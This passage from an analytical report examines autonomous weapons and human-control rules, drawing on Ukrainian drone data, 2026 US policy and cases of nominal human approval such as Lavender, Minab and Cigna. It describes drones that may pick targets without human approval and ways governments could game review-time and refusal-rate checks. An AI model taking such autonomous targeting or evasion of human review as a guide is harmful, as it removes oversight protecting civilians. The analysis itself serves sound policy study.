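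Armies can also learn from mistakes in conventional war. After a thousand attacks, an air force knows roughly how often its software picks the wrong target, and it can correct the faults. That should make autonomy less error-prone over time and the human-control rule harder to keep. A nuclear force can run exercises and simulations, but it cannot find out how its launch software behaves in a real war without fighting one.

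## Battlefield data: how much military advantage full autonomy gives

Drone makers and armed forces say autonomy is militarily useful because it resists jamming, acts faster, needs fewer operators and costs less. An attacker can get much of this advantage while a person still approves every target. The gain from defection, *g*, is only the extra advantage from removing that approval, so estimates of what "AI drones" add usually overstate *g*.

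### A better hit rate with the same human choice

The most useful figures come from Ukraine, where pilots use live video to steer small first-person-view drones into their targets. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that using software to guide the last stretch of the flight raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

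These estimates come from interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them. CSIS reports no trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Some of the companies sell such equipment, and crews may save guided drones for the targets they are most likely to hit. The software also aims only to hit within a reasonable radius, so a drone that hits a tank may disable it without destroying it.

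The average number of drones per hit is one divided by the hit rate.

| Drone and pilot | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Unguided, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Software guides the final approach | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

Guidance multiplies the hit rate by 3.5 to 8, although CSIS summarizes the improvement as three to four times. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Much of the software's benefit comes from providing skill that most pilots lack, and soldiers can learn to use the software in a day or less.

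Nearly all of this advantage is compatible with a human-control rule. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, the pilot flies to the target area, finds a target on the video and switches on the lock. The software takes over only after that. If the radio link fails a second later, a person has still approved that particular attack, though nobody can call it off.

This limits how large *g* can be in such attacks. Guidance saves between about 3.6 and 8.8 drones per hit. A fully autonomous drone that never missed would still use one drone per hit, so removing the pilot's choice could save at most another 0.4. The limit doesn't cover attacks that pilots never attempt because they expect to lose the link before they find a target.

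Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, 10,000 were AI-enhanced. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that they want as much autonomy as helps them fight, but that people should still decide whether to attack.

### Approving a target despite jamming

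Jamming is the strongest military argument for removing the human, because it can cut the link the human uses to approve a target. But the portable Russian jammers that protect a vehicle or a gun reach only about 200–300 metres, according to CSIS, while targeting software in combat recognises targets from about a kilometre away on average. The pilot can therefore approve the target before the drone enters the jammed area.

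Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, which draws on New York Times reporting, describes such an attack in the Kharkiv region. Russian jamming had stopped two ordinary drones aimed at a team of Russian drone operators in abandoned warehouses. The third drone was a Bumblebee, a newer model with guidance software. After the crew selected the target, the pilot pressed a button and the software took over. The crew then lost contact, but the drone flew on and exploded against the building.

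Jamming across a wide area is harder to overcome, since it can cut the link before anyone has seen a target. The VGI-9 can hold its altitude, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone, where the pilot can resume searching. Operators can also keep control of a drone through a fibre-optic cable. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that the cable adds weight and reduces the drone's payload and endurance. The cable can also snag.

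Comparing autonomous drones with radio-controlled ones can therefore exaggerate *g*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jamming stops every radio-controlled drone, fibre-optic drones hit half the time and autonomous drones hit three-quarters of the time. Three hits would take, on average, six fibre-optic drones or four autonomous ones. Autonomy would then reduce the number of drones needed by a third compared with fibre-optic control, even though it would look indispensable in a comparison with radio control.

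Long distance does not always rule out human control either. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. CSIS found that people mainly fly its final approach manually, and one operator described this being done against a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how they maintain the link to the drone.

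A refinery also does not move, so an officer can choose it as a target before launch and the drone can carry out that decision without a link. However, the officer will not know who is near the fuel tanks when the drone arrives. *g* is larger for a truck that must be found after launch, beyond the reach of a cable and under jamming that covers the whole area.

### When seconds matter

Pilots in Ukraine see their video two or three seconds late. A truck at 64 kilometres an hour travels 36 to 53 metres in that time, enough to make a hand-steered drone miss. Once the pilot has chosen the truck as a target, onboard software steers the drone without that delay. The only remaining delay is the time the pilot takes to choose, and on a long supply road those few seconds will seldom save the truck.

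Air combat is faster. In the AlphaDogfight trials, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in August 2020, a program by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The program received exact information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides. It also made head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid human pilots to make because of the risk of collision. In 2023, software flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board, but DARPA did not publish who won.

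These trials tested how well software flies and aims against a single opponent known to be hostile. Under a human-control rule, a commander could approve the attack on that aircraft and leave the manoeuvring to the machine, so little of a 5–0 result would count towards *g*. More of the result would count if several unknown aircraft appeared at once and the software had to decide which were enemies.

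The argument that full autonomy's speed matters is strongest in defence. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second, first seen at 20 kilometres, arrives in 67 seconds. An operator who takes ten seconds to approve each interception can approve six at most, and fewer in practice because the interceptors also need time to fly. A Shahed, the slow Iranian-designed drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, takes nearly seven minutes to cover the same distance, so the operator could approve about 40.

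Distances are shorter at the front. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS it plans sentry drones that would watch the sky above a trench, launch by themselves and destroy an approaching drone. If a sentry first detects an attacker 300 metres away, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it has about 11 seconds to react. An operator watching delayed video would have about eight seconds.

This doesn't mean *g* is large for a rule about attacks in general. If a rule exempts automatic missile defence, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed, a state can have this speed without cheating. But defensive systems may also need to hit launchers and aircraft, and could misidentify the people inside.

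Speed can also harm the side that has it. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which players could set their weapons to different levels of autonomy. Some players used the settings to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. This is a reason to lower *g*, but a single game with a handful of players cannot show by how much. A wargame also does not independently test the weapons, because its designers must decide beforehand how often autonomous and human-approved forces hit their targets.

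### Fewer operators, lower cost

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants machines to replace its own soldiers in direct combat. In December 2024 it attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people operated all of them remotely, so the robots kept soldiers out of danger while people still made the decisions.

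The number of operators a human-control rule requires depends on how closely the attacks follow one another. If approving a target takes 30 seconds, one operator could approve 120 attacks an hour, provided the targets appeared at even intervals. But if 100 drones all reached their targets within the same two minutes, the force would need 25 operators, because each could approve only four. *g* is therefore highest for a massed attack meant to overwhelm a defender. An army could save operators by spreading the attack over an hour, but it would then lose the overwhelming effect. Approving targets takes much less training than flying a drone, however, so the 25 operators need not be skilled pilots.

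The cost savings also come mostly from cheap guidance. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. Russia's Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, initially cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Bondar reports that the Molniya comes with basic homing software as standard. The operator picks the target, and the drone follows whatever contrasting shape it has locked on to, even if the link fails. It resists jamming about as well as a fibre-optic drone, without needing a cable.

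Removing the human saves the operator's time and perhaps a modem. It may also require a more expensive computer, because finding a target takes more processing power than following one.

An army also doesn't always want the cheapest hit. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that a Shahed costs about $35,000 and hits its target less than 10 per cent of the time, so each hit costs more than $350,000. It still ranks the Shahed as the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal. A drone that misses can still use up an interceptor, and it doesn't need full autonomy to do so.

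### What the Hornet and the V2U decide for themselves

The drones that matter most for *g* are those that might choose a target after launch. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that machine learning in both armies' drones was limited and that both were still working towards fully AI-driven drones. Two designs have since raised the question of whether either army has built one.

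Ukraine's Hornet drone comes from Perennial Autonomy, founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Schmidt considers the war one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). The Hornet costs about $5,000 and carries five kilograms of explosive up to 200 kilometres, according to TechRadar's *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date*. Ukraine uses drones of this class against supply convoys far behind the front, and RSIS (2026), a Singaporean institute, describes their guidance as semi-autonomous.

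Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym* reports that Russian engineers who took apart wrecked Hornet drones found a radio control channel on frequencies that the Russian army also uses, so jamming the drone would jam Russian radios too. The channel uses LoRa, a protocol that carries too little data for live video, though perhaps enough for a small still picture. The Hornet doesn't need a permanent link. It follows roads at a height of as little as five metres, locks on to a target from half a kilometre away and strikes at 200 kilometres an hour, which leaves nine seconds between lock and impact.

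This evidence does not show whether an operator approves each truck as a target or chooses only the road. Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator, claims in Mail.ru's *Кнутов раскрыл секрет дронов ВСУ с искусственным интеллектом* that Hornets select their own targets from stored images, and that the images include ambulances and civilians. He gives no evidence for either claim.

The evidence about Russia's V2U is better. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in V2Us that came down in June and July 2025. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator, but they carried an Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Nobody can approve a target after launch if the drone has no receiver, so an operator must have chosen the target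 beforehand or left the choice to the drone.

Bondar's other evidence is weaker. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But V2Us still carried modems weeks later, so an operator may have redirected the seven. Bondar acknowledges that she is inferring from photographs that the drones recognise one another by coloured markings on their wings. Much of the material came from Ukrainian sources, and Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russian weapons attack indiscriminately, just as Knutov has an interest in arguing the opposite.

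A wreck usually looks the same whether a person or software made the decision, but the missing modem is an exception. A state that wanted to hide full autonomy could keep a modem on board, which would add only a little weight. Video is less reliable evidence. A recording of a Lancet hitting a Ukrainian naval drone seemed to show the software steering at the end, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the flight path thought a person had probably been in control.

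Bondar's account of the V2U does not include a hit rate. Comparing that rate with the hit rate of guided drones with human approval, under the same jamming, would be the closest thing to a direct measurement of *g*.

Some designs fall between these two. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, using a map a human had drawn. A person had limited the choice of target but had not approved the attack, so this is full autonomy in the sense used here, though a government could easily describe it as human control.

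### Whether better machines need more human judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay dispute the assumption that better AI makes people less necessary in war. They distinguish two parts of a decision. Prediction fills in missing information, for example that a shape under a net is probably a howitzer. Judgement determines what is worth doing about it, given the ammunition left, any nearby village and the purpose of the operation. AI makes prediction easier, and when one of two things that people use together becomes easier to get, the other usually becomes more valuable. If software finds 500 possible targets a day where scouts used to find 50, an army has ten times as many judgements to make.

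They also argue that AI works best with plentiful, reliable data and a clear objective, and that both are rare in war. An enemy will try to spoil the data. CSIS found that both sides in Ukraine use decoys and new camouflage, so developers have to keep retraining their software. A high hit rate in the first month of a campaign may not last, so a government should expect a smaller *g* from full autonomy.

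This is a good argument for keeping people in command, but a weaker one for requiring someone to approve each attack, because a commander can exercise judgement in advance. For example, a commander can order a machine to attack any tank east of the river until dawn, and the machine can apply that order repeatedly. Whether that is good enough depends on how much can change before dawn. If refugees may be on the road, the commander needs somebody to look. If the V2Us did choose the May 2025 attack themselves, either the rule they were given was too crude or its makers did not mind the result.

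Missile defence fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory rather well, although it is usually cited against it. An object approaching a ship at 300 metres a second is easy to classify, and the objective of protecting the ship and its crew is set in advance. With good data and a clear objective, people have little left to judge. The same reasoning would not justify letting a machine choose which trucks to attack on a road that civilians also use.

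Software suppliers also have doubts. NDTV reported that Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon used in operations against Iran, fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

### American policy in 2026

Governments act on what they expect autonomy to do, and US expectations currently exceed what the evidence from Ukraine supports. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg News obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report in June. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

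Speed and the adversaries' progress are separate reasons. The argument from speed is that a force that waits for people will lose to one that doesn't, which is a claim about *g*. The adversaries' progress matters even in the assurance game, because it makes complying alone more dangerous.

The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and says autonomy raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This statement can be consistent with the doctrine, because the passage on complete autonomy is in a chapter about the future.

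In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, and told it to review the directive every year. The existing version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require anyone to approve each attack. The memorandum is dated 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

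The memorandum says competitors already use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It cites no evidence for this, and the V2U is at most evidence about Russia. An official who believes this of China would put the chance of Chinese compliance well below the two-thirds that the assurance game requires. Trump reached his understanding with Xi five months after the memorandum.

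Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want the command to start operating by 1 October 2027 and intend to send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January. Their memo is dated 30 November, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting. It defines the mission as building affordable unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange". Most of that is possible with a person approving each target.

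The command is still a proposal. Trump can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate committee's draft defence act provides for a similar command. In October the army issued orders to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028 and to expand careers in robotics. If Legro was right that armed services respect the limits that suit their habits, a service that builds careers and budgets around autonomy will be harder to hold to a human-control rule in ten years than it is now.

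The Pentagon's internal checks on its AI projects are thin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and a project can fall short of the principles without removing human control.

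Chinese planners can read Bessent's account of what Trump agreed to in November and the April doctrine that the US government did not mean to publish. If they believe the doctrine, it gives them the same reason to prepare for full autonomy as it gives American commanders.

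## Human approval in name only: operator experiments and reports from use

A government whose armed forces approve targets without really judging them has given up human control, but it can still truthfully say that a human is always in the loop.

Human approval can become a formality in several ways. An officer who has 20 seconds for each target can read a name and little else. An officer with an hour does no better if the screen shows only a score and a map reference, because neither could reveal a mistake. Software can make approval the default, so that an attack goes ahead unless somebody objects before a deadline. An army can also give its officers enough time and information but require written justification only for refusals, in which case they will soon learn that approving is less trouble.

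One person needs about 5.6 hours to review 1,000 proposed targets at 20 seconds each, and about 167 hours at ten minutes each. Nominal approval therefore saves about 161 hours. Suppose 100 of the targets are wrong, and the longer review catches half of them while the shorter one catches none. The longer review then takes a little over three extra hours for each mistake it avoids. Whether an army thinks that time is well spent depends on whom the mistakes would harm.

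The labour saved doesn't make the gain from defection, *g*, very large, since 21 officers could give all 1,000 targets the longer, ten-minute review in one eight-hour shift. *g* is larger if the targets will have moved by then, or if a proper review takes much longer than ten minutes. At four hours per target, the review would take 500 officers a full shift.

### Evasion and drift leave the same record

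A government may deliberately choose nominal approval by promising a rival that officers will approve every attack, then demanding more attacks than they can examine. Nominal approval can also develop without anyone ordering it. The software starts proposing far more targets, and the reviewers check less because they find it is usually right. Their commander likes the faster pace and asks no questions.

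In both cases, the log contains an officer's name, a time and an approval for each attack, so an outside observer with the whole log could not tell evasion from drift. Even internal documents might not help, because a government that wants to evade the rule doesn't need to issue an incriminating order. It can let the number of proposals grow without hiring more reviewers.

The difference affects deterrence because a government considering evasion can weigh *g* against the loss that would follow an alarm, but nobody makes that calculation when reviewers drift into approving in name only. In that case, the threat of retaliation helps only if it leads the government to check on its own officers.

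Drift also makes alarms weaker evidence of bad faith. Suppose an alarm occurs in 30 per cent of months with nominal approval and 5 per cent of months with real review. If an honest government's officers drift into nominal approval in three months out of ten, that government sets off the alarm in 12.5 per cent of months. A rival that had put the chance of deliberate, constant cheating at 10 per cent should raise its estimate to 21 per cent after an alarm, compared with 40 per cent if honest governments never drifted.

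### When people defer to a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is better.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was right.

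Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People also switched more in the harder rounds, and less if they had done well during practice. These rates include cases where switching was the right thing to do.

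Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguished good switches from bad ones. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where careful participants could see the right answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

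Those percentages understate deference because they include many trials in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than deference, is probably inflated. The analysis covers 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. These totals are close to the roughly 524 and 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

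Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. For the civilians, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It also means that an army can make its officers more deferential by telling them that a system is well tested. In the experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever participants were told about testing.

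The cadets' results are encouraging for human control, but the task was easier to do well than a real review. Every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of targets usually sees the machine's answer first. Nobody faced a superior who wanted more targets. The cadets could also do the task themselves, getting 77 per cent right when practising. The civilians got 52 per cent, close to chance, although practice scores did not account for the difference in deference between the groups. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

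Long experience with an accurate machine may make officers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a targeting system is wrong once in 200 cases, an officer who reviews 100 targets a day will encounter a mistake about every other day, and will probably never learn about the ones they approve.

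American military accidents show that both distrusting automated systems and deferring to them can be dangerous. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In 2003 errors by the Patriot air defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

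### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972, is the best-known report of nominal approval in war. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, software the army used in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require anyone to examine the underlying intelligence. One called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said he would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target, just enough to check that the target was a man. The officers knew that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

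Checking only that a target is male would catch few of those errors, even if the check took an hour. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, notes that the data used to train Lavender reportedly included some civil defence workers. If the software learned to mark people like them, a reviewer would have to find out what the man did for a living to catch the error.

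The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its published reply to the Guardian, it says it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Some of these statements are compatible with the officers' account, since a directive can require an examination that busy officers skip. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the two sides disagree about whether Lavender makes predictions. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post, in an investigation carried by NZ Herald, that it scores each person on how likely they are to be a militant.

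The Post's findings confirm part of Abraham's report and complicate the rest. Vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, far longer than the 20 seconds in Abraham's report. The figures may describe different steps, since an analyst could spend an hour on a file and the approving officer 20 seconds. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the army reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions. Another source said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer still had to sign off on every recommendation.

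In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted, and cite a Washington Post article from December 2024. If that article is the investigation that NZ Herald carried, it supports their point about commanders' choices, but its sources also described attacks with no confirmation. Almost all the sources in both investigations are anonymous. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them full access to its systems.

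If the accounts are right, the army's practice resulted partly from an order and partly from drift. Somebody decided to accept one source instead of two. One of the Post's sources thought this was acceptable in wartime, but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work". Other changes had already made it harder to object. Senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and the intelligence unit behind the software had removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. These removals are the closest thing in the accounts to a penalty for refusing, though the people removed were managers, not officers who had turned down targets.

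The shortage of time was partly due to the chosen pace of the bombing. The army's target centre had about 300 soldiers and worked around the clock. If 100 of them had been on duty at all times and had done nothing else, they could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people in under three days. At five hours each, they would have needed 11 weeks. The centre could therefore have looked briefly at every file, but investigating each one fully would have required many more analysts or far fewer attacks.

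Lavender is evidence that an approval can involve very little, but Israel was not breaking a promise to a rival. It had not signed the 2023 political declaration on military AI, which is not binding. +972 Magazine itself stressed that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons and that people had decided how to use the software.

### Human review in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN-backed mission counted more than 150 dead, and the Pentagon's investigators found that 123 of them were children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what is known about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

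The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. Walls and separate entrances had since divided the school from the base, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

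American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. In earlier wars, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, including checking whether each one suited the aims of the operation. Before this attack, they did much of that work in minutes using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources for planners. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike killing* relays officials' explanation that some staff expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams had reviewed the Minab site.

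Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The staff therefore relied on a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for. Palantir has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The tool may catch mistakes like the one at Minab, but it also gives reviewers another reason to assume that the software has already checked the intelligence.

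The available reports do not show that software decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If they are right, the strike complied with a rule that a person must approve each attack. But the person who approved it seems not to have known that the target was a school.

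On the published evidence, Minab looks more like drift than evasion. It is harder to tell how much AI contributed. People had failed to update the database, and officers working entirely by hand from the same record could have made the same mistake. Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have required only seven people on duty at a time, but the extra time would have helped only if they had checked recent images or something outside the database. NDTV reported that some targeting experts now want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a human to review.

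Smaller staffs may make such mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to perform as well with 20 people as a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had with more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 probably moved and sorted information, so doing without them took no judgement out of the process. But a staff of 20 also has fewer people who might question why a supposed military compound has a playground. The Pentagon has not published how long reviewers spent on each target in Iran or how many they refused, so outsiders cannot tell how often approval was nominal.

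### Firms that keep a person in the process

Companies face similar rules. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm". To prevent this, guidance from European data-protection authorities requires the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026 and also cover dismissals. They count a person's involvement only if that person can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the power to change the decision.

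Courts have found it hard to tell whether a firm meets this standard. Uber said that its staff had investigated several drivers before closing their accounts for suspected fraud. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that the decisions were not solely automated. In 2023 an appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same process even though they could demand documents and question the company, which a rival government could not do.

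In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed batches of refusals for claims that software had selected for rejection. Over two months the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, they would have needed about 50,000 hours. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payments. Patients could not tell how long a doctor had looked at their claims, and the figures became public only because reporters obtained internal records.

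In 2023 the European Court of Justice took a different approach in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Under this test, what determined the decision matters more than who signed it. But the test is hard to apply to a very accurate system, because even a careful reviewer would agree with it nearly every time.

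### Gaming the measures

A treaty could try to define real control with numbers. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has urged Washington and Beijing to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they do not use the same words for different levels of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A shared definition would reduce good-faith disagreement, but a government that wants to evade the rule would look for the easiest way to meet it.

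If a rule requires at least ten minutes for each target, an operator can open 30 files at staggered times and approve one every 20 seconds. Each record will show ten minutes, but the operator will get through 1,000 targets in about six hours. An inspector can catch this by comparing the records with staff rosters, because 1,000 separate ten-minute reviews require 167 hours of work. To pass that check, the government would have to invent operators or hire people to sit in front of screens. If it hired people, it would be paying for most of the labour that nominal approval was meant to save, and would gain little by not letting them review the targets.

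Refusal rates are easier to fake. If the rule sets an expected refusal rate of 10 per cent, a government can add 111 obviously bad targets to 1,000 real ones and have its officers refuse the bad ones. Careful review can also produce a low refusal rate. If 10 per cent of targets are wrong and reviewers catch half of them without refusing any good ones, the refusal rate is 5 per cent. Officers who refuse 5 per cent of targets at random produce the same rate but catch, on average, only one in 20 of the wrong targets.

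Requiring the software to give reasons for each recommendation could backfire. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs make users check the output independently. An army could, for example, require officers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the aircraft experiments did. But the army could evade this requirement by showing officers the software's answer on a second screen beforehand.

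A better test is to slip known mistakes into the list of targets and count how many the reviewers catch. If 50 mistakes are planted, reviewers who usually spot half of all mistakes will reject about 25, while those who refuse 5 per cent of targets at random will reject two or three. Chance will almost never make the two groups look alike. The reviewers must not know which targets are planted, and the tester has to remove those targets before anyone attacks them.

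A rival could hardly run this test, because it would need access to live targeting, and the government under test could warn its officers or put its best ones on duty that day. A government can test its own forces much more easily. It would learn whether its officers had drifted, which it could not reliably learn from the approval log or by asking them. It could then reduce the number of proposals or add reviewers. A government that is evading the rule has no use for the result, and if the remedy would slow the war, one that only suspects drift may prefer not to know.

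## Incidents with an unclear author: deniability and attribution

A government may be unable to explain an attack because it never checks how its machines and officers behave, but it can also pretend not to know when it knows exactly what happened.

*Attribution* means establishing who caused an event, and whether someone ordered it or it was an accident. If a drone sinks a patrol boat, the victim needs to know whose drone it was, whether a person ordered the attack and whether the owner intended the result. Someone can order an attack without intending its result. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, everyone knew whose missile it was, and the crew had fired on purpose. But according to Lawfare, the American investigation called the result "a tragic and regrettable accident" because the crew thought the airliner was a fighter jet.

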